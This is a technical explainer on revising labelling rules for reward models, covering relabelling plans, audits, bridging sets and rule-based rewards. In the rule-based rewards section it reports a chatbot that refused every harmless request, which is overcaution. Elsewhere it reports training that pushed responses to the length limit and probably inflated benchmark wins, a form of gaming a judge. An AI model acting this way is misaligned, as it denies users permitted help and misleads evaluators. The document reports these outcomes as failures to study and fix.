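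The researchers should test both a clarification and a reversal, varying the share of old labels in each. The formula predicts that the reward model's estimate for the changed cases will rise linearly with that share. It might rise more slowly if the input includes the rule's text, because a capable language model may already favor the new reading and need fewer new labels to adopt it. The researchers could then train a chatbot with each reward model and count how often it gives the kind of answer the revision was meant to allow. An estimate of 0.32 instead of 0.05 might make the chatbot avoid such answers altogether, or it might make little difference if they earn a high enough reward for helpfulness.

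## How can a rule be changed midway without spoiling the data?

A reward model trained on labels from two wordings of a rule learns something between them, so a developer who edits a rule also has to decide what to do with the labels collected so far. The main options have different costs and go wrong in different ways:

| Option | What the developer does | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
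| Pilot, then freeze | Tests the rule on a small sample, then stops editing it | Pilot labels that go unused | Rare cases turn up after the freeze |
| Revise between batches | Saves edits for the next batch | Raters keep using a wording known to be faulty | Each batch follows a different standard |
| Discard old labels | Trains only on labels from the new wording | Many good labels lost | Some kinds of response have too few labels |
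| Relabel everything | Has raters judge every response again | The whole labelling budget a second time | Raters may have changed as well as the rule |
| Relabel affected cases | Has raters judge only what the edit touches | Finding those cases | Missed cases keep the old verdict |
| Keep everything and record the version | Gives the reward model each label with the wording behind it | Labels needed under both wordings | The reward model ignores the difference |

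### Freezing the rule and recording its versions

The simplest way to avoid mixed labels is to finish editing the rules before the real labelling starts. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for annotating the reasoning in Chinese court decisions. Several annotators independently label some pilot documents. The team discusses their disagreements and revises the guidelines, repeating this until disagreement falls to an acceptable level. The pilot labels are used only to test the guidelines. In the formal stage, at least two annotators independently label each text, and they must follow the final guidelines without adding rules of their own.

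A pilot will miss rare cases. If one response in 500 concerns a pension, a pilot of 200 responses has a 67% chance of containing none, while a dataset of 50,000 will have about 100. Chen and colleagues allow later clarifications to their guidelines if the existing data stay comparable. They also want every label to be traceable to a guideline version, and every major rule change to have a date and a stated scope. Their document is a working draft with no results, so it is evidence of good practice but doesn't show how much the practice helps.

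Greene (2021), in *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation*, gives similar advice to companies that hire labelling contractors. The best contractors store the version number of the instructions with every label and use semantic versioning, a software convention in which the number shows how large a change is. A developer could move a rule from version 1.3 to 1.4 for a clarification and to 2.0 for a reversal. Storing only the date of each label is less reliable, because some raters may keep using the old wording for days after an edit.

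A developer who can't freeze the rule can hold edits until the end of a batch, but raters will then produce more labels that need replacing. Setting aside the affected responses, such as those about borrowing, and letting raters continue with the rest would waste less work.

Content analysts, who code texts for social research, have a stricter standard. They measure reliability on labels from coders who worked independently under the same instructions. Changing the codebook breaks that condition, so they usually recode the earlier material. Recoding after every edit to a behavioral rule would take a lot of work, and would be mostly unnecessary if the edit affects few responses.

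Discarding old labels takes less work than correcting them, but it can distort the data. Greene gives the lowest grade to contractors who throw flawed data away instead of correcting it, because this can introduce bias. If a developer dropped every old label on general financial recommendations, the reward model would have to score such recommendations based on its remaining examples. If those were mostly personal recommendations that broke the rule, the model might penalize general ones too.

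### Finding the labels that an edit touches

Relabelling only the affected cases requires some way to find them. In guideline-centred annotation, the method that Ruggeri and colleagues tested on news sentences, raters record which clauses of the guidelines apply to an item and don't assign a label. A separate table, which the raters never see, converts each clause into a label. For the financial-advice rule, the table might look like this:

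| Clause the rater records | Resulting label |
|---|---|
| Bases a recommendation on the user's circumstances | Violation |
| Chooses an option for a user who asks what to do with their own money | Violation |
| Makes a general statement about investing | No violation |

Suppose the company decides to allow bare choices such as "Index fund". The developer changes one entry in the table, and every response recorded under only that clause gets its new label without anyone rereading it. If the company instead redefines "the user's circumstances", the developer can send only the responses recorded under that clause back to raters. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that clause records could reduce the work of relabelling when guidelines change, though they didn't test this.

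Clause records are less useful when an edit extends a rule to something new. If the old rule never mentioned borrowing, the developer can't find the responses about mortgages by searching for a clause. Raters also often choose different clauses for the same response. In the study, alpha for the choice of clauses was 0.29 in one batch and 0.39 in the other, compared with 0.46 and 0.58 for the resulting labels. A developer should therefore retrieve a response if any of its raters cited the edited clause.

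Annotators also needed longer with this method, about 150 minutes per 100 sentences compared with 60 for ordinary labels. At those speeds, 50,000 responses would take 1,250 hours instead of 500. If each edit affects 4,000 responses, relabelling them by clause takes another 100 hours, while a developer who can't tell which responses are affected would need 500 hours to relabel everything. Labelling by clause would then take less total time from the second edit onward. These speeds come from four people and one task, and a keyword search for "mortgage" or "loan" might find most of the affected responses in very little time.

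### A relabelling plan for 50,000 labels

Suppose a developer has 50,000 labeled examples, and a search finds 4,000 that an edit to the rule might affect. Raters relabel those 4,000 under the new wording. The other 46,000 keep their old labels, but the search may have missed some affected examples, so the rule's owner checks a random sample of 300 from that group.

If the edit changes none of the 300 verdicts, the developer can estimate how many affected labels the search could have missed. If a share p of the 46,000 verdicts should change, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

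p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, or roughly 460 missed labels. If the owner found one changed verdict, the bound would rise to about 1.6%, or 720 labels.

The plan takes 4,300 judgements instead of 50,000. The effect of 460 wrong labels would depend on where they are. If they were on the same kind of response as the 4,000, about a tenth of the labels on that kind would be wrong, and the reward model's estimate would be off by about 0.1. It would be worse if all 460 concerned one subject that the search missed, such as pensions, because the reward model would learn the old rule for that subject. The owner should therefore also check some responses that closely resemble the relabelled ones.

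The owner should do the audit because ordinary raters make too many random errors. With a 5% error rate, their new labels would differ from the old ones on nearly 30 of the 300 responses even if the edit changed nothing. The owner can instead read each response under both wordings and count only the verdicts that the edit changes.

### Separating the edit from rater drift

Random errors also affect the 4,000 relabelled responses, and the raters may have become stricter or more lenient since they gave the original labels. To separate these changes from the effect of the edit, the original raters relabel a sample of old responses, called a bridging set, under both wordings during the same weeks.

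In an invented example, the set contains 400 general recommendations:

| When raters judged them | Wording | Labelled violations |
|---|---|---|
| Originally | Old | 200 (50%) |
| Now | Old | 168 (42%) |
| Now | New | 24 (6%) |

The violation rate fell by 44 percentage points. Rater drift accounts for 8 of these, because the rate fell from 50% to 42% with no change in wording, and the edit accounts for the other 36. A developer who compared only the original labels with the newest ones would have credited the edit with all 44.

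The rates can hide changes in opposite directions, so it's worth counting how many individual verdicts changed too. Some would have changed anyway. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, deal with this in their tests of model judges by calculating

excess changes = share changed under a new wording − share changed when the same prompt is repeated.

Correcting for how often a judge changes its verdicts on an identical prompt can make a large difference. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts when the researchers reworded a safety policy without altering its meaning, which made it look like the least stable of four small judges. But it also changed 6.8% when they repeated the same prompt, so the rewording added only about 1%.

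Raters may remember their earlier answers, so the developer should leave a week or more between the two wordings and have half the raters start with each wording. If raters who saw the new wording first give different labels under the old wording than raters who started with it, they probably carried the new standard over. The set should also include responses that the edit isn't supposed to affect, since changed verdicts on those would reveal a side effect.

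### Reward models that read the rule

A developer can also keep all the labels and include the rule wording each one was based on in the reward model's input, as Sparrow's classifier did with its rules. The model can then learn a separate violation rate for each wording instead of one average. When using the trained model, the developer always supplies the current wording. Old labels remain useful for cases where both wordings give the same verdict.

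Raters need to label the same kinds of response under both wordings. Otherwise, the reward model may still fail to separate the rule change from a change in length. The bridging set helps provide this overlap.

Even then, the model may ignore a small edit because learning to distinguish the two wordings lowers the training loss less than learning most other patterns does. In the earlier example of 6,000 old and 4,000 new labels on general recommendations, learning a separate rate for each wording lowers the average loss on those responses from 0.627 to 0.495. But if those responses make up only 2% of the dataset, the loss on the whole dataset falls by less than 0.003.

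*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested whether classifiers use the rules they receive. It took conversations that broke a rule on a list and deleted only that rule from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% if it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier built to apply whatever policy it is given, did so in only 36%, so training a model on rule texts evidently doesn't ensure that it relies on them.

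In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) made smaller edits to the rules given to a classifier they had already trained, such as rules on who could receive data and how long someone could keep it. They tested it on 30 cases whose correct verdict changed with the edit and 30 whose verdict didn't. The classifier had two outputs, each of which gave a verdict on every case. One was right under both wordings in 21 of the changed cases and all the unchanged ones, but it missed a cut in the time limit for keeping data from 90 days to 30. The other was right in all 30 changed cases, and only the unchanged cases showed that it made mistakes, wrongly flagging six cases of keeping data for 14 days, which the rule allowed.

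Developers can train models to pay more attention to the wording. *SingGuard* (2026) describes training examples that pair the same content with several edited policies, with the correct verdict worked out again for each. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a similar design to test image classifiers, keeping the image fixed and changing only the policy. A model that ignores the policy can't get both verdicts right when they differ. Li and colleagues also designed their training data so that no two examples had the same list of rules. A bridging set already suits this kind of training because each response has a label under both wordings.

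The developer should give a model judge the rule's text without its administrative details. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to a policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of those changes were probably random, but the developer can avoid the risk by keeping the version number only in the database.

### When model judges do the relabelling

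Model judges are cheap enough to relabel everything. At the price Han and Kim paid per call, 50,000 new labels would cost about $90, so the developer may not need to search for affected cases. People can then spend their time on the golden set and the audit.

This works only if the judge stays the same. Liu and colleagues trained the same small model on the same medical criteria with five different judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. The judges also affected the model's style. In a test with a 4,000-character limit, 97% of responses reached the limit after training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

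A developer who edits a rule and upgrades the judge in the same week can't tell which of them changed the labels. Running the new judge on a bridging set under both wordings separates the two effects. Comparing the old and new judges' verdicts under the old wording shows the effect of the upgrade, and comparing the new judge's verdicts under the old and new wordings shows the effect of the edit.

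Rearranging a rule can change the labels even when the judge stays the same. When Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions to the front without changing their content, DeepSeek-V3.2's excess rate of changed verdicts was 9.1%. GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model, had no excess changes across three kinds of harmless rewording, but it changed 59% of its verdicts when a strict policy became lenient. The problem may therefore be smaller with stronger judges.

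If people gave the original labels, relabelling with a model also replaces their reading of the rule with the model's. The developer should compare the two readings on a human-labelled sample before overwriting any labels.

### Scoring with the current rule during training

A developer can avoid building up a stock of old labels by having a model apply the current rule while the chatbot trains. Mu and colleagues developed an early version of this at OpenAI in 2024, called rule-based rewards. They broke a safety policy into simple statements about a response, such as whether it contains an apology or judgmental language. A grader model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true, and the chatbot's reward is

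R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model. The researchers fitted the weights w on synthetic responses, so that responses that followed the policy better earned more. This took a couple of minutes on a laptop. They needed people to label only 518 responses, which they used to tune the grader's prompts.

An improved prompt applied to all the data at once, but mistakes in the human labels took longer to fix. The first chatbot trained with human safety labels refused every harmless request in the test set. The instructions had asked annotators for varied responses but hadn't specified how many should be wrongful refusals, so the reward model was trained on too few wrongful refusals with low ratings. The researchers discovered this only after training the chatbot, and had to add refusals to the data by hand.

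In the final human evaluation, rule-based rewards scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe content with answering harmless requests, compared with 91.7 for the corrected human labels. The human labels produced a slightly safer chatbot (100% of its responses were free of unsafe content, against 97.3%), but it answered only 84.7% of harmless requests, against 97.0%. A chatbot trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so on this measure the rules gained little over having no safety training. The most relevant result for a changed rule is that adding rule-based rewards to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels made the chatbot safer and reduced needless refusals by 10%, without any relabelling.

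Newer methods change the criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with human-written criteria for each prompt. At every training step, a language model compares eight pairs of responses, one in each pair from the current chatbot and the other from an earlier version. It turns the differences into new criteria, and a grader scores the responses on the longer list before the chatbot is updated. Training uses GRPO, and all the responses it compares are scored on the same criteria, so an update doesn't mix scores from two versions of the list.

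The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is now old. People wrote the criteria for the expert and general tests, and those criteria stayed fixed.

| Test | Human-written criteria only | With criteria added during training |
|---|---|---|
| General requests, score | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Expert questions, score | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, accuracy on science questions | 36.2 | 38.1 |
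| AlpacaEval, wins against a reference model | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 30.4 |

Most of the gains are about two points. The AlpacaEval gain is 8.6 points but shrinks to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of it probably came from longer responses.

Methods from 2026 differ mainly in when they update the criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the chatbot and the model that writes the criteria together, within every training step. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) waits until the existing criteria no longer distinguish between responses, and uses a frozen judge when training the model that writes new ones. The similarly named *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps a fixed set of base criteria and lets others change. It also reports that a simpler method of evolving criteria barely beat static ones, with average scores of 53.19 against 52.90 in one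 set of runs and 59.07 against 59.05 in another.

*RARE* (2026) has the cleanest test of a single revision. The researchers trained two branches from the same saved copy of a model, one with the original criteria and one with the revised criteria, using the same data in the same order. After 20 steps, the branch trained with the revised criteria produced video scripts that scored better on fixed measures for all three types of video tested. This comparison shows how a revision affects training, much as a bridging set shows how it affects labels, though 20 steps is a short test.

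These methods mostly revise criteria because the chatbot already meets them, not because raters disagreed about the wording. That makes sense for criteria about a script's quality, but a rule against financial advice shouldn't become stricter just because the chatbot has learned to follow it. A developer could adapt the division in *EvoRubric* by keeping the owner's behavioral rules fixed and letting only the quality criteria change. Changing the reward also doesn't undo earlier training, so a chatbot that has learned to refuse bare choices will need further training before it starts giving them.

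### Clarifications, extensions and reversals

What to do with the old labels depends on how the edit changes their verdicts, and one edit can affect different cases in different ways. Suppose a new version of the financial-advice rule settles the status of general recommendations, covers borrowing for the first time, and allows bare choices. The owner should judge a few dozen responses of each kind under both wordings, and then sort the kinds as follows:

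| Change | Example | State of the old labels | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | General recommendations about investing | Split between two readings | Relabel split cases and those with only one label, then check a sample of the unanimous ones |
| Extension | Remarks about mortgages | Raters' guesses about a case the rule left out | Search by subject and collect new labels |
| Reversal | "Index fund" | Consistent, but now wrong | Remove from training at once, then convert by clause or relabel |

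A clarification can effectively reverse a rule if the owner picks the reading that most raters had rejected. Nearly all the old labels may then be wrong, even though the raters were nearly unanimous, so the owner should check the verdicts rather than assume that a small edit changed little.

The developer can then proceed in this order:

1. Save the new wording with a version number, a date and a list of the kinds of response it should affect. Keep those responses away from raters until the wording is final.
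2. Take reversed labels and old guesses about newly covered cases out of training.
3. Relabel the affected cases. If a model judge gave the original labels and is still available, use it to relabel everything.
4. Have the owner audit 300 of the labels that stay as they were. If the edit changes any of those verdicts, find out what they have in common and search for more.
5. Label a bridging set if the raters or the judge may have changed since the first labels.
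6. Retrain the reward model and test it only on verdicts under the new wording, with separate results for changed and unchanged cases.

A developer should keep the old labels on changed cases only if the reward model takes the rule's text as input. Before relying on the model, they should run it on the same responses under the old and new wordings and check that its verdicts change where they should and nowhere else.
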